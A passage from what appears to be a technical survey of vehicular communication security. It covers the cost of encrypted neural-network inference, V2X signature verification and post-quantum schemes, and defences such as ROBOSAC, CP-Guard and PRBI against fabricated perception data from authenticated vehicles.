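Most measurements are for classifiers, which give an image a single label and are simpler than detectors. Prins and Mann tested CrypTFlow2 and the newer Cheetah, two protocols that combine secret sharing with homomorphic encryption. *SecONNds* (2025) describes a faster system of the same kind, which prepares triples for its comparisons in advance. *NPUFHE* (2026) runs inference using only homomorphic encryption on an Ascend NPU, a chip built for neural networks. *Peregrine* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs an encrypted version of the smallest YOLOv5 detector, YOLOv5n, without the last stage, which produces the boxes.

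| Source | Network and task | Hardware | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecONNds* | SqueezeNet, classification | GPU | 2.8 s |
| Prins and Mann, Cheetah | SqueezeNet, classification | Two 8-core computers, 941 Mbps link | 25.5 s |
| Prins and Mann, Cheetah | ResNet50, classification | The same | 108 s |
| *NPUFHE* | ResNet-20, classification of 32-by-32-pixel images | Ascend NPU | 9.9 s |
| Ling and colleagues | YOLOv5n, detection, 512 by 512 pixels | One CPU thread | 2.5 hours |
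| Ebel and colleagues | YOLO-v1, detection, 448 by 448 pixels | One CPU thread | 17.5 hours |

A car at 50 km/h travels 39 metres in the 2.8 seconds that SecONNds takes to process an image. That time also depends on a very fast connection, because the two sides exchange 420 mebibytes (440 megabytes) per image. Sending that much in 2.8 seconds requires about 1.3 gigabits a second. At 27 Mbps, the capacity that Xu and colleagues assumed for vehicle radio, the transfer alone would take more than two minutes. At the 1.6 Mbps that Wu and colleagues measured, it would take 37 minutes.

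Ling and colleagues expect GPUs or FPGAs to be about 1,000 times faster than their single CPU thread, which would cut YOLOv5n's detection time to about 9 seconds, still 267 times the 33.3 ms deadline. The speedup measured in *NPUFHE* is smaller, at 82 times, from 811 seconds on a CPU to 9.9 seconds on the NPU.

Some lower figures are averages over many images processed together. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports 8.86 seconds per image for ResNet-20, but the images are processed in batches of 512, each of which takes about 76 minutes. The method also needs 99 gigabytes of memory. *FEnc²* (2026) reports a batch average of 0.05 seconds per image on a workstation GPU, but for a tiny network for recognizing handwritten digits.

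Encrypting only the sensitive part of an image also saves time. In *Encrypt What Matters* (2026), encrypting a 32-by-32-pixel region instead of the whole image cut the time for the classifier VGG-11 from 4,518 to 251 seconds. The server can see everything outside the region, so a vehicle would first have to run its own detector to find faces and number plates.

### More energy than running the network in the car

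Prins and Mann also measured the energy used by the client, which would be the vehicle. It took 772 joules to classify one image with SqueezeNet and Cheetah, about 6,800 times the 0.1135 joules that EnergyShield's much larger network used per image on a vehicle computer. The hardware differed, but not by enough to explain the gap. At 30 images a second, the vehicle's side of the protocol would draw about 23 kilowatts, more than twice the power needed to drive the car.

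CrypTFlow2 drew about 10 watts on the client's side instead of 30, but it took 80 seconds instead of 25.5 and used slightly more energy overall. Prins and Mann recommend it for battery-powered devices with a strict power limit. A car can easily supply 30 watts, so it would gain little from the slower protocol. Prins and Mann also slowed the connection in steps to 3.89 Mbps, but didn't run CrypTFlow2 at that speed because it had already become impractical.

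With purely homomorphic inference, the client only encrypts and decrypts, so the server does most of the computation. But in *Encrypt What Matters*, encrypting a whole image took 3.4 to 5.4 seconds, depending on the network.

*A Framework to Optimize the Energy Cost of Securing Neural Network Inference* (2024) describes a program that chooses the protocol and network that use the least energy for a given accuracy and time limit. With a limit of 33.3 ms, the program could not choose any of the combinations in the table.

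### Accuracy lost to rounding and approximation

Secret sharing works with whole numbers, so the protocols store fractions in fixed-point form. If 1.25 becomes 125 and 0.33 becomes 33, their product is 4,125, which stands for 0.4125. To return to two decimal places, the two sides must divide by 100 and drop the remainder, which leaves 41, or 0.41. This step is trivial on ordinary numbers but needs another secure protocol on shares, and ResNet50 has 98 layers of such steps. CrypTFlow2 gives exactly the same output as the unencrypted fixed-point network, while Cheetah allows small errors in order to run faster.

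CKKS calculations are also approximate. In the ReLU version of ResNet-20, encryption changed the outputs by an average of about 0.035 but had no clear effect on accuracy across 1,000 test images. Ebel and colleagues checked ResNet-50 on only one encrypted image, so the model's accuracy under encryption is unknown.

Approximating the activation function has a larger effect. Ling and colleagues replace ReLU with a polynomial that works out to about

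0.150 + 0.5x + 0.299x² − 0.0166x⁴

The polynomial stays within 0.15 of ReLU between −3 and 3 but soon diverges outside that range. At x = 6, it gives about −7.6 instead of 6. Ling and colleagues therefore rescale the numbers before each activation and briefly retrain the network. The scaling is fixed after training, so an unusual scene or an image designed by an attacker might still push some numbers out of range, a possibility they did not test.

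On the MS COCO photographs, their changes lowered YOLOv5n's mAP@0.5 from 45.7 to 42.7 and the largest YOLOv5's from 68.9 to 65.0. These losses are much smaller than the 16 points lost on driving scenes by Underload, the training defence against latency attacks. The main obstacle to using encrypted detectors in cars is therefore their running time.

### Tasks that can wait

A vehicle does not need every answer within milliseconds. For example, a map provider could classify its picture of a new road sign hours later. On a connection as fast as the one Prins and Mann used, ResNet50 with Cheetah could classify 100 such pictures from a parked car in about three hours. The car's share of the work would use 77 watt-hours, enough to drive about half a kilometre.

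The car could instead classify the sign itself and send only its type and location, which would take almost no time or data. Cryptographic inference is useful only if the provider's network is too large to run in the car or the provider wants to keep it secret. A manufacturer's own detector is already installed in the car, so the manufacturer has less reason to hide it from the car's computer.

Incident review is a more convincing use. After a collision, an insurer might want to analyse the car's video with its own network, while the owner does not want to hand over pictures of passengers and passers-by. The encrypted YOLOv5n would need about 25 hours on a single CPU thread to process ten frames, one from each of the last ten seconds, which is slow but acceptable for an insurance claim. Processing all 300 frames from those ten seconds would take a month, or about 45 minutes with the hoped-for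 1,000-fold speedup. The owner would have to decrypt the results and pass them on, so the insurer would need a way to check that the owner had not changed them.

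## Signing and checking vehicle messages

Anyone with a suitable radio can broadcast to nearby vehicles, so before a vehicle uses shared perception data, it has to check the digital signature to establish who sent it. The check takes computing time before the data can reach the detector or tracker, and the signature takes up radio capacity.

### What a signed message contains

IEEE 1609.2 is the main standard for securing V2X messages. It is used most for the basic safety message, in which each vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and heading ten times a second. The vehicle sends this message unencrypted because everyone nearby needs to read it, and adds a signature computed from the message and a private key that only the vehicle holds. Receivers check the signature with the matching public key.

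Receivers also need a reason to trust the public key, so the sender supplies a pseudonym certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key without naming the vehicle. The certificate lists the types of message its holder may send and the region and period in which it is valid (Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026, *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*). Each vehicle holds a pool of certificates and typically changes to a new one every five minutes so that an eavesdropper cannot track it by its certificate. Each certificate is valid for up to a week (Twardokus, Bindel and colleagues, *When Cryptography Needs a Hand*).

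The certificate is larger than the rest of the message combined. Abrar and colleagues count 39 bytes of driving data, 28 bytes of headers, a 64-byte signature and a 170-byte certificate, for a total of 301 bytes. To save space, the vehicle sends the full certificate only in every fifth message. The other four carry an 8-byte digest, a value computed from the certificate that the receiver uses to look up its stored copy. These messages are 139 bytes long, so the average message size is about 171 bytes.

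This saving causes a delay when two vehicles first meet. A receiver that has only the digest cannot check the signature, so it may have to wait up to 400 ms for the certificate. A car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time, and if the message with the certificate is lost, the receiver waits another half a second. Once vehicles have been near each other for a while, most repeated certificates are wasted. Twardokus and colleagues found that more than 90% of certificate transmissions gave receivers no new information.

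### What a valid signature proves

IEEE 1609.2 uses a signature scheme called ECDSA, which works with points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible for today's computers. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the point K = kG, where G is a fixed point that everyone knows. To sign a message m, the sender picks a random number r, computes the point R = rG, takes its first coordinate x, and computes

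s = (H(m) + xk) / r

H(m) is a hash of the message, and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime. The signature consists of x and s, at 32 bytes each. The receiver computes

(H(m)/s)G + (x/s)K

Since K = kG, this equals ((H(m) + xk)/s)G, which is rG, or R. The receiver accepts the message if the first coordinate of the resulting point is x. Changing even one bit of the message changes H(m), so the coordinate no longer matches x.

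A valid signature and certificate show that the message came from the holder of a certified key, that the holder may send this type of message, and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The sender also cannot plausibly deny having sent it. A signed time stamp lets receivers reject recordings of old messages.

A message with a valid signature can still be false, because a car that hasn't been hacked can sign a sensor error and a hacked one can sign a report of an object that doesn't exist. Messages signed with different certificates may also come from the same vehicle, since each vehicle holds several valid certificates at once.

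### Five hundred checks a second

A car with 50 neighbours, each sending ten messages a second, must check 500 signatures a second. At 2 ms each, these checks fully occupy one processor core. Certificates add little work because a receiver checks each one once and stores the result, as Jin, Zhou and Papadimitratos (2024) describe in *Future proofing Secure V2V Communication against Clogging DoS Attacks*. If each of the 50 neighbours changes certificates every five minutes, the car makes ten extra checks a minute.

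Two milliseconds is a reasonable middle figure for checking one message. Jin and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Accountable, Scalable and DoS-resilient Secure Vehicular Communication*, assume 4 ms for an ordinary on-board unit. At that speed, the unit could keep up with only 25 neighbours. They also cite a recent hardware accelerator that takes about 1 ms and would be busy half the time with 50 neighbours.

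The type of certificate also affects how long checking takes. By default, the US system uses implicit certificates, which contain a short value that the receiver uses to reconstruct the public key. Twardokus and colleagues give a maximum message size of 226 bytes with implicit certificates and 330 bytes with ordinary ones. *Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (2026) found that reconstructing the key slowed checking on a commercial on-board unit. However, a receiver could store the reconstructed key so that it does this work only once per certificate.

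The 500 signatures take 0.26 Mbps of radio capacity at 64 bytes each. The complete messages take about 0.69 Mbps, already a large part of the 1.6 Mbps that Wu and colleagues measured on real radios. ML-DSA-44, a newer scheme designed to resist quantum computers, uses 2,420-byte signatures, which alone would take 9.7 Mbps.

Signature size is a problem for short, frequent messages, such as safety messages and lists of detected objects. It matters much less for large messages. One ML-DSA-44 signature would add only 4% to the 59.5-kilobyte feature map that Wu and colleagues transmitted.

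### Checking only some messages

A receiver can save time by checking only some signatures. In *Verify-on-Demand*, Weimerskirch and Krishnan proposed processing each message first and checking its signature only if the threat of a collision is high. Most messages never lead to a warning, so their signatures would not need checking.

This works better for driver warnings than for perception. Shared boxes or feature maps affect the car's list of objects as soon as the car fuses them with its own data. If the car checked messages only after fusing them, a sender with no certificate could add false objects or carry out a latency attack like CP-FREEZER, which otherwise requires a vehicle with valid credentials.

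*Feasibility of Verify-on-Demand in VANETs* (2016) found a "massive denial of service weakness" in verify-on-demand, even for warnings, and recommended checking every message. An attacker could probably exploit the weakness by sending many forged messages warning of imminent collisions, since each would require a check.

Checking messages at random avoids that problem but often misses isolated forgeries. If a receiver checks one message in five, a single forged message has an 80% chance of going unchecked. For a forger who sends ten messages a second, the chance that a full second of messages goes unchecked is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. Random checks would therefore usually expose a persistent forger within a second but offer little protection against one false report of emergency braking.

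In a doctoral thesis, Muhammad (2024) chose more carefully which messages to check, partly by comparing each sender's claimed position with the physical characteristics of its radio signal. Checking only the selected minority cut the authentication delay by 85% but raised the risk of accepting fakes. The checks used TESLA, in which the sender authenticates a message with a secret key and reveals the key afterwards. Jin and Papadimitratos object that once the key is public, anyone could have produced the message, so it is no longer evidence against the sender.

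### Checking signatures in batches

Batch checking tests several signatures with one equation. Naskar, Brunetta and colleagues, in *Authentication Framework with Enhanced Privacy and Batch Verifiable Message Sharing in VANETs*, use a variant of ECDSA that sends the whole point R instead of only its first coordinate. The receiver can then add up the equations for many messages:

Σ b<sub>i</sub>R<sub>i</sub> = (Σ b<sub>i</sub>H(m<sub>i</sub>)/s<sub>i</sub>)G + (Σ b<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>/s<sub>i</sub>)K

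Each b<sub>i</sub> is a random weight. Without the weights, an attacker could send two false signatures whose errors cancel out. The right side needs only two point multiplications for the whole batch, instead of the two per message that separate checks would need. The left side still needs one per message, but short weights make these multiplications quick.

The equation has a single public key K, so it suits a series of messages from one vehicle. With 50 senders, the last term needs a separate multiplication for each key, which removes part of the saving. Naskar and colleagues report that their method checks at least twice as many messages in 300 ms as related schemes.

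A failed batch test shows only that at least one signature is invalid. *An Identity-based Batch Verification Scheme for VANETs Based on Ring Signature* (2021) recommends splitting the batch in half, testing each half, and repeating this with any half that fails. Finding one invalid signature among 64 this way takes 13 tests, one for the whole batch and two after each of six splits.

An attacker can easily nearly eliminate this saving. If eight false signatures are spread evenly through the 64, every group of eight or more fails, and the receiver needs 63 tests to find them all, only one fewer than checking each message separately. Naskar and colleagues likewise found that batch checking performs best when fewer than half the signatures are false and the false ones are adjacent. Batch checking therefore helps when traffic is dense and the signatures are valid, but loses its advantage when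 an attacker floods the channel with forgeries.

### Floods of forged messages

Even without credentials, an attacker can fill a message's signature field with random bytes in almost no time, but the receiver must run a full check to find out that the signature is false. The attacker can force a second check by inventing a new certificate for each message.

Jin and Papadimitratos estimate that a 6 Mbps channel can carry around 2,000 safety messages a second, eight times as many as an on-board unit can check at 4 ms each. The 1 ms accelerator could check only half of them. If the unit checks messages in order of arrival, the queue grows until genuine messages expire before the unit reaches them. In simulated floods, between 50% and nearly 100% of genuine messages expired this way.

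In one defence, receivers check the newest message first. Each genuine message also carries hashes of messages its sender has already checked, so one successful check can confirm several other messages in the queue. Receivers still check the signatures of some of those others at random, to catch vehicles that vouch for false messages.

A hash chain helps the receiver choose which messages to check first. The sender repeatedly hashes a secret number and releases the results in reverse order, one per message. The receiver hashes each new value once and compares the result with the previous value. This is much faster than checking a signature, and an attacker cannot compute the next value in advance. Messages that pass this test move to the front of the queue, but the receiver still needs a valid signature to accept them.

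In the simulations, the defence kept the average delay during a flood to 50 ms, and fewer than 1% of genuine messages expired. However, the defence makes every message longer, and a sender must delay an urgent warning until a regular message has announced it. It cannot help if the flood fills the channel and stops genuine messages from arriving.

A flood of messages can also delay the car's own perception if the signature checks share a processor with the tracker. Giving the checks their own core or chip would confine the delay to shared data.

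### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could work out a vehicle's ECDSA private key from its public key and sign messages as that vehicle. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (Yoshizawa, Abidin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST proposes to disallow ECDSA after 2035. Abrar and colleagues expect cars sold today to stay in use for nearly 15 years.

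They also warn that attackers could record data now and decrypt it later. That risk hardly applies to safety messages, which are sent unencrypted. A forged signature is useless once its certificate has expired, so the danger begins when attackers can break a key while it is still in use.

The replacement schemes all need more space. The message sizes below use Abrar and colleagues' method, and the last column is for 500 signatures a second.

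| Scheme | Signature | Public key | Message with certificate | Message with digest | Radio capacity for signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 64 bytes | 65 bytes | 301 bytes | 139 bytes | 0.26 Mbps |
| Falcon-512 | 666 bytes | 897 bytes | 1,735 bytes | 741 bytes | 2.7 Mbps |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes | 3,904 bytes | 2,495 bytes | 9.7 Mbps |
| SPHINCS+ (128s) | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | 8,060 bytes | 7,931 bytes | 31 Mbps |

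The US rules for C-V2X radios allow at most 2,481 bytes in one time slot. A message signed with ML-DSA-44 exceeds this limit by 14 bytes even without its certificate, and SPHINCS+ signatures are far too large, so only Falcon-512 fits of the three.

Abrar and colleagues simulated vehicles at a city crossroads sending messages signed with ECDSA or Falcon-512 to a roadside unit, with a target of 90% delivery. With a clear line of sight, ECDSA met the target at up to 30 vehicles per kilometre, but Falcon-512 met it only at 10. At 20 vehicles per kilometre, 95% of ECDSA messages arrived, compared with 80% of Falcon-512 messages. Each Falcon-512 transmission takes up 40% of the channel's width, so transmissions collide more often. Where buildings blocked the signal, neither scheme reached 90% at any density.

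These figures may understate the size of Falcon-512 messages. A certificate has to include the authority's own signature, but the calculation uses the same 105 bytes for everything except the public key, whichever scheme is in use. Adding a 666-byte Falcon signature would bring the largest message to around 2,400 bytes, barely under the limit.

The study concludes that radio capacity is the main obstacle and that computing time is negligible. Its simulated delays cannot support the claim about computing time because they exclude both signing and checking. Better evidence comes from Yoshizawa and colleagues, who measured about 1 ms to check an ML-DSA-44 signature on a Cohda MK6C, a commercial on-board unit. Many of their averages are whole numbers, so the timer may have dropped fractions of a millisecond, but even 2 ms would be no worse than typical figures for ECDSA.

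### Protecting the certificate first

Twardokus and colleagues avoid putting a large signature on every message. In their design, the certificate authority signs each certificate with a quantum-resistant scheme, while vehicles continue to sign most messages with ECDSA. Vehicles split each large certificate across several messages and, to make room, learn to send certificates less often when their neighbours already have them.

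The design assumes that early quantum computers might break an ECDSA key within a week but not within five minutes. It therefore limits each signing key to five minutes. A faster quantum computer would defeat the design, so it is a temporary measure.

The researchers tested it with commercial Cohda MK6 units, software-defined radios in cars on real roads, and simulations. It added an average of 0.39 ms per message. They designed it for DSRC, an older Wi-Fi-based radio system that allows 2,304 bytes per message. For C-V2X, they put the practical limit at 437 bytes in a 10 MHz channel, which is too small for even one Falcon-512 signature. The higher limit that Abrar and colleagues use applies to a 20 MHz channel.

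### Group signatures in 23 fragments

Changing certificates every few minutes gives only limited privacy, because messages signed with the same certificate can still be linked to each other. A group signature shows that some member of a group signed the message without revealing which one, though a manager can identify the signer after an incident. Blanco-Casal, Rejo-Iglesias and colleagues built a quantum-resistant version for hazard warnings (*Quantum-Seeded Distributed Post-Quantum Group Signatures for 5G V2X Communications*, 2026). In their system, roadside units check the signatures and forward valid warnings.

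Signing took 4 ms and checking 11 ms, but size caused more trouble. Each warning has 32,128 bytes and travels in 23 fragments, and losing any one fragment destroys the message. If the channel loses 1% of fragments, the chance of losing the message is

1 − 0.99<sup>23</sup> = 20.6%

In the tests, 77% of warnings arrived. Sending each one four to six times raised this above 95% but added even more radio traffic.

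In a lower-overhead mode, the car sends one group signature when it enters a roadside unit's area, along with a temporary ML-DSA-65 key that signs its later warnings there. Each warning needs 3,429 bytes in three fragments and takes less than 1 ms to check. With ten warnings in one area, this mode sends 79% less data, but an observer can link all ten to the same car.

The full group signature could not protect ordinary safety messages. Checking 500 signatures a second, at 11 ms each, would take 5.5 seconds of processor time every second. Each signature also uses up a one-time certificate. Obtaining 100 certificates took 19.7 seconds, and a car sending ten messages a second would use them up in ten seconds. Every roadside unit also holds the group manager's secret key, so an intruder in one unit could create false members of the group.

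### Replacing the signature with a proof

ZKS-PQC, the framework by Yoshizawa and colleagues, leaves the large public key and signature out of the message. The sender still computes the signature but instead transmits a compact zero-knowledge proof, which is meant to show that the sender has a valid signature without revealing it. Every message is 1,644 bytes, whichever signature scheme the sender uses.

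The abstract reports that message size falls by more than 95% for all schemes, but the detailed results show this only for the bulkiest. The reduction is 75% for ML-DSA-44, from 6,516 bytes, and 41% for Falcon-512, from 2,765 bytes. The original messages are large partly because each also contains a full certificate and an ECDSA signature for older receivers. Even after the reduction, the messages are more than five times as long as today's 301 bytes.

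The added processing is a bigger problem. On the Cohda unit, signing with ML-DSA-44 and making the proof took 83 ms, and checking the proof took 11 ms. Preparing ten messages a second would keep one core busy 83% of the time. One core could check about 90 messages a second, enough for nine neighbours sending at that rate.

The current version also does not resist quantum computers, because it uses a proof system called Bulletproofs, which depends on the same kind of mathematical problem as ECDSA. Yoshizawa and colleagues acknowledge this and know of no quantum-resistant replacement that is fast enough.

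It is also unclear what the proof establishes. The published procedure checks the proof without using the message or the sender's quantum-resistant public key. Making the proof took about 80 ms for every signature scheme, although SPHINCS+ and Falcon signatures are checked with very different calculations. A proof that a signature is valid would normally take longer to make if the signature check were more complicated.

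Few of the post-quantum results come from vehicle hardware, and only one of these studies included radio tests on the road.

| Study | Main result | Where it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Twardokus and colleagues | 0.39 ms added per message | Commercial on-board units, radios in cars, simulation |
| Yoshizawa and colleagues | 83 ms to send, 11 ms to check | Commercial on-board unit, computing only |
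| Abrar and colleagues | Falcon-512 reliable only in light traffic | Simulation |
| Blanco-Casal and colleagues | 11 ms to check, 77% delivered | Ordinary computers with emulated 5G links |

### Hermes' Seal and proofs about perception

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover the content of a message. *Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) aims to let a car prove that its perception output satisfies a public rule without revealing its sensor data or its neural network. A regulator writes the rule and turns it into a fixed set of equations. The car enters private values, such as its detector's confidence, and the public values it broadcasts. It then computes a proof of about 128 bytes that the equations hold, and adds an ordinary signature.

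In the main example, a car tells the vehicles behind it about a stop sign around a bend and proves that it still has room to stop. At speed v and with a reaction time t, the distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

where μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 13.4 metres a second, with a reaction time of one second and μ = 0.75, the car needs 25.6 metres.

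The published equations prove less than this. Both the distance needed and the actual distance are public, so a receiver could compare them without any proof. The equations do not calculate either distance from the car's private speed and position. The written rule also requires the detector's confidence to be above the threshold, but the equations give the result "safe" whenever it is below, so a car that had failed to detect the sign would pass.

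On a PC with an RTX 4070 GPU, making the proof took 8 ms and checking it took 1 ms. On the PC's CPU, the times were 18 ms and 3 ms. If the proof ran on the same GPU after the detector, 8 ms would use more than half of the 13.3 ms of slack in the earlier time budget. A vehicle computer would probably be slower. Checking 500 proofs a second at 3 ms each would fully occupy one and a half CPU cores, in addition to the signature checks.

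In a second example, a regulator audits a detector without seeing its output. The car generates a proof of how many objects the detector found in a set of test images. With five images and 20 objects, this took 87 ms on the GPU, which is fast enough for an occasional audit.

Hermes' Seal is fast because it checks only simple rules about the detector's output. Proving that the network itself ran correctly takes much longer. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a proof took 20 to 30 seconds for one image classifier.

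This leaves the proof open to false input, because the equations apply to whatever numbers the car enters. A hacked car can enter 95% confidence for a stop sign that no camera has recorded and still obtain a valid proof. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this, yet their design has the receiver treat accepted data as "validated truth" and pass it to path planning.

They suggest using a trusted execution environment to attest that the real network processed real sensor data. That could stop the hacked car from sending made-up numbers, but it could not stop attacks on what the camera sees, such as the projected pedestrian described earlier.

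## Detecting false data from authenticated vehicles

A correctly signed message can still contain false data, so receivers also need consistency checks, which test whether shared data agrees with other evidence. Many of these checks repeat fusion and detection, which uses up the time left before the deadline.

### What a certified sender can fabricate

Data fabrication means sending perception data that differs from what the sender's sensors recorded. The attacker may be the vehicle's owner or someone who has broken into its computer. Either can add, hide or move an object. When vehicles share only selected features, the attacker can also manipulate which features are selected.

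The difficulty of an attack depends on what the vehicles share. If they share finished bounding boxes, the attacker only has to add a false box to the list. If they share LiDAR points, the false points must look like those a real object would return. If they share feature maps, the false map must still change the detector's output after the ego vehicle has merged it with maps from honest vehicles. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* treats this last case as the hardest for the attacker, and most published defences address it. The attacker usually knows the shared detection network but has only 50 to 100 ms to prepare each message.

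A defence can do very well on AP and still miss a false object that makes a car brake. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a crude attack that distorted the whole scene lowered AP@0.5 by 62.7 points, while an attack that added one false object near the victim lowered it by only 1.8 points.

### Searching for neighbours that agree

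Several defences use the ego vehicle's own detections as a reference. The vehicle runs the detector once on its own feature map and once on that map merged with some neighbours' maps. If the two lists of objects differ too much, the defence flags at least one of those neighbours as suspect.

ROBOSAC chooses the neighbours at random. It adapts random sample consensus, an established method for fitting a model to data that contains outliers. If a share r of the neighbours are attackers, a random group of s neighbours contains none of them with probability (1 − r)<sup>s</sup>. To find an honest group with confidence p, the program needs

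N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − (1 − r)<sup>s</sup>)

tries, rounded up. With 40% attackers and groups of two, the chance of an honest group is 0.6², or 0.36. For 99% confidence, N is log(0.01)/log(0.64) = 10.3, so the program needs 11 tries.

The formula assumes a large number of neighbours. If two of five neighbours are attackers, only three of the ten possible pairs are honest, which raises the number of tries to 13. A program that never repeated a failed pair would find an honest pair within eight tries. Checking the five neighbours one at a time would take only five checks.

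*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) replaces random sampling with a binary search. It splits the neighbours into two groups and checks each group. It accepts everyone in a group that passes, and keeps splitting a group that fails until it has isolated the attackers. Unlike ROBOSAC, it does not need an estimate of the number of attackers. Finding one attacker among 16 neighbours takes at most eight checks.

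The advantage disappears in small groups. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method, compares it with ROBOSAC for five neighbours at attacker shares from 20 to 80%. ROBOSAC averaged 7.1 checks and the search by halves 6.7, while testing each neighbour separately takes only five. The search by halves averaged fewer than five checks only with a single attacker, when it needed 4.8. ROBOSAC's longest search took 46 tries, although five neighbours form only ten pairs, so the program must have repeated groups that had already failed.

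The theory behind the search also contains a mistake. If α is the chance that an honest group fails a check and β is the chance that a group with an attacker passes, Hu and colleagues show that the chance of misclassifying a vehicle is at most

(α + β) × m × ⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉

for m attackers among n vehicles, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. They conclude that with α + β at 1%, up to 100 vehicles and ten attackers, this chance stays below about 2%. Their formula actually gives 0.01 × 10 × 7, or 70%. The real error rate may be much lower, but the proof does not establish it.

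CP-uniGuard was nevertheless accurate in tests. On recordings from the DAIR-V2X dataset, an attack cut average precision (AP@0.5) from 59.4 to 36.6. CP-uniGuard raised it to 58.3, while ROBOSAC raised it to 42.2.

CP-uniGuard's agreement score does not fall when an attacker adds a false car in the ego vehicle's blind spot. For each box in the ego vehicle's own list, the program finds the best match in the merged list and measures the differences in confidence and position. Hiding a car that the ego vehicle can see therefore lowers the score, but extra boxes in the merged list do not affect it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that colluding attackers could exploit blind spots. They also warn that the program may reject honest neighbours if the ego vehicle's own sensors fail.

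### Training a program to recognise false data

*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) checks feature maps before fusion, so it needs no extra detections. It subtracts each neighbour's feature map from the ego vehicle's and gives the difference to a neural network trained to separate honest senders from attackers. Subtraction removes much of the background that both vehicles recorded. The 42,200 labelled training and test examples were made from a simulated dataset with five types of attack.

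When the changes to the maps were moderate, CP-Guard+ detected 97.4% of false maps and wrongly flagged 0.09% of genuine ones. With five neighbours each sending ten maps a second, that would still cause about 160 false alarms an hour. For smaller changes, the detection rate fell to 82.1%.

A trained detector may also miss attack types that were not in its training data. Hu and colleagues tested this by leaving one type out of training at a time. At the smaller perturbation size, average detection fell to 73.6%, and detection of one simple attack fell from 56.8% to 28.6%. They did not test attackers who knew about CP-Guard+ and tried to evade it.

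*GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines a trained model with agreement checks. Earlier checks could penalise an honest car for reporting a cyclist whom the ego vehicle cannot see, because the two cars' lists would differ. GCP therefore multiplies each disagreement by the ego vehicle's confidence in its own view of that spot. A mismatch that would count as 0.9 on a clear stretch of road might count as 0.1 behind a lorry.

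This weighting would make false objects in blind spots easier to hide, so GCP also checks how doubtful objects move. It links each one to boxes in the previous five frames, and a network trained on normal motion reconstructs the path. A large reconstruction error suggests that the object is false. An object with no matching history receives a fixed penalty. At ten frames a second, a full history takes half a second to collect, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

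Tao and colleagues tested their defence, GCP, against an attack that places errors where the victim vehicle sees poorly. GCP's AP@0.5 was 6.3 to 12.6% higher than those of four other defences. Against more ordinary attacks, its advantage was less than 1%. GCP has to fuse and detect separately for each neighbour, so its workload grows with the number of neighbours.

### Using geometry and past behaviour

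CAD, a defence that Zhang, Jin and colleagues presented at the 2024 USENIX Security conference, checks detected objects against occupancy maps shared by the vehicles. To make its map, each vehicle divides its surroundings into a grid and marks each cell as free, occupied or unknown. CAD reports a conflict if the merged detections place a car on ground that one of the vehicles has marked as free. It can also report a conflict if the detections show no object in an occupied area.

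The comparison needs no extra run of the detector, but the maps take up radio capacity. A map covering 100 by 40 metres with half-metre cells has 16,000 cells, and at two bits per cell it takes 4 kilobytes. Five of these maps would fill the roughly 20 kilobytes that the radios tested by Wu and colleagues could carry in 100 ms. Compression would make the maps smaller, because neighbouring cells are often the same.

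MATE, a method published in 2025, gives each vehicle a trust score based on how well its detections have agreed with other evidence over time. According to *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), MATE has to track objects and work out which vehicles should be able to see them. This extra work lets MATE treat a vehicle's failure to detect a reported pedestrian as evidence against the report only if the vehicle had a clear view of the crossing.

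A trust score takes time to become useful because a vehicle that has just come into range has no history. An attacker can also behave honestly until the attack.

### Two checks per frame

Yu and colleagues designed PRBI (Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference) for cases where even the ego vehicle's own data may be false. Its reference is the list of objects from the previous trusted frame, since most objects move only a little in a tenth of a second. PRBI measures the similarity of two lists as

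matched objects / (objects in list 1 + objects in list 2 − matched objects)

The similarity between consecutive frames was about 0.8 in ordinary driving and rarely exceeded 0.3 under the attacks tested. PRBI starts checking when the similarity falls below 0.35.

It then divides the vehicles into two groups, runs fusion and detection for each group, and compares both results with the reference. It does this twice per frame, regardless of the number of vehicles. Each vehicle gets credit when its group passes.

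If the groups were random, the chance that a group contained none of k attackers would be about 1/2<sup>k</sup>. PRBI reverses this relationship to estimate the number of attackers:

m = log<sub>2</sub>(1/η)

Here η is the share of checks passed, counted for every vehicle. If a quarter of the checks have passed, η is 0.25 and the estimated number of attackers is two.

After the first estimate, PRBI groups vehicles by suspicion rather than at random. It rounds m, the estimated number of attackers, down and puts that many of the most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in the other. If m is too low, at least one attacker remains in the second group, both groups fail, η falls and m rises. If m is high enough, the second group passes and m falls. These corrections push m towards the true number. Rounding to the nearest whole number would make m settle 0.5 below it.

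PRBI also estimates the probability that each vehicle is honest. A vehicle whose groups have never passed has a probability of zero, and PRBI excludes it once the estimate has settled. The method therefore depends on attackers failing every check. In tests with five vehicles, PRBI identified every attacker. When two of the five were attackers, it also wrongly excluded 6% of honest vehicles.

PRBI averaged 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for CP-Guard's search by halves. The last two figures match those in the CP-uniGuard paper, where ROBOSAC was given the share of attackers in advance.

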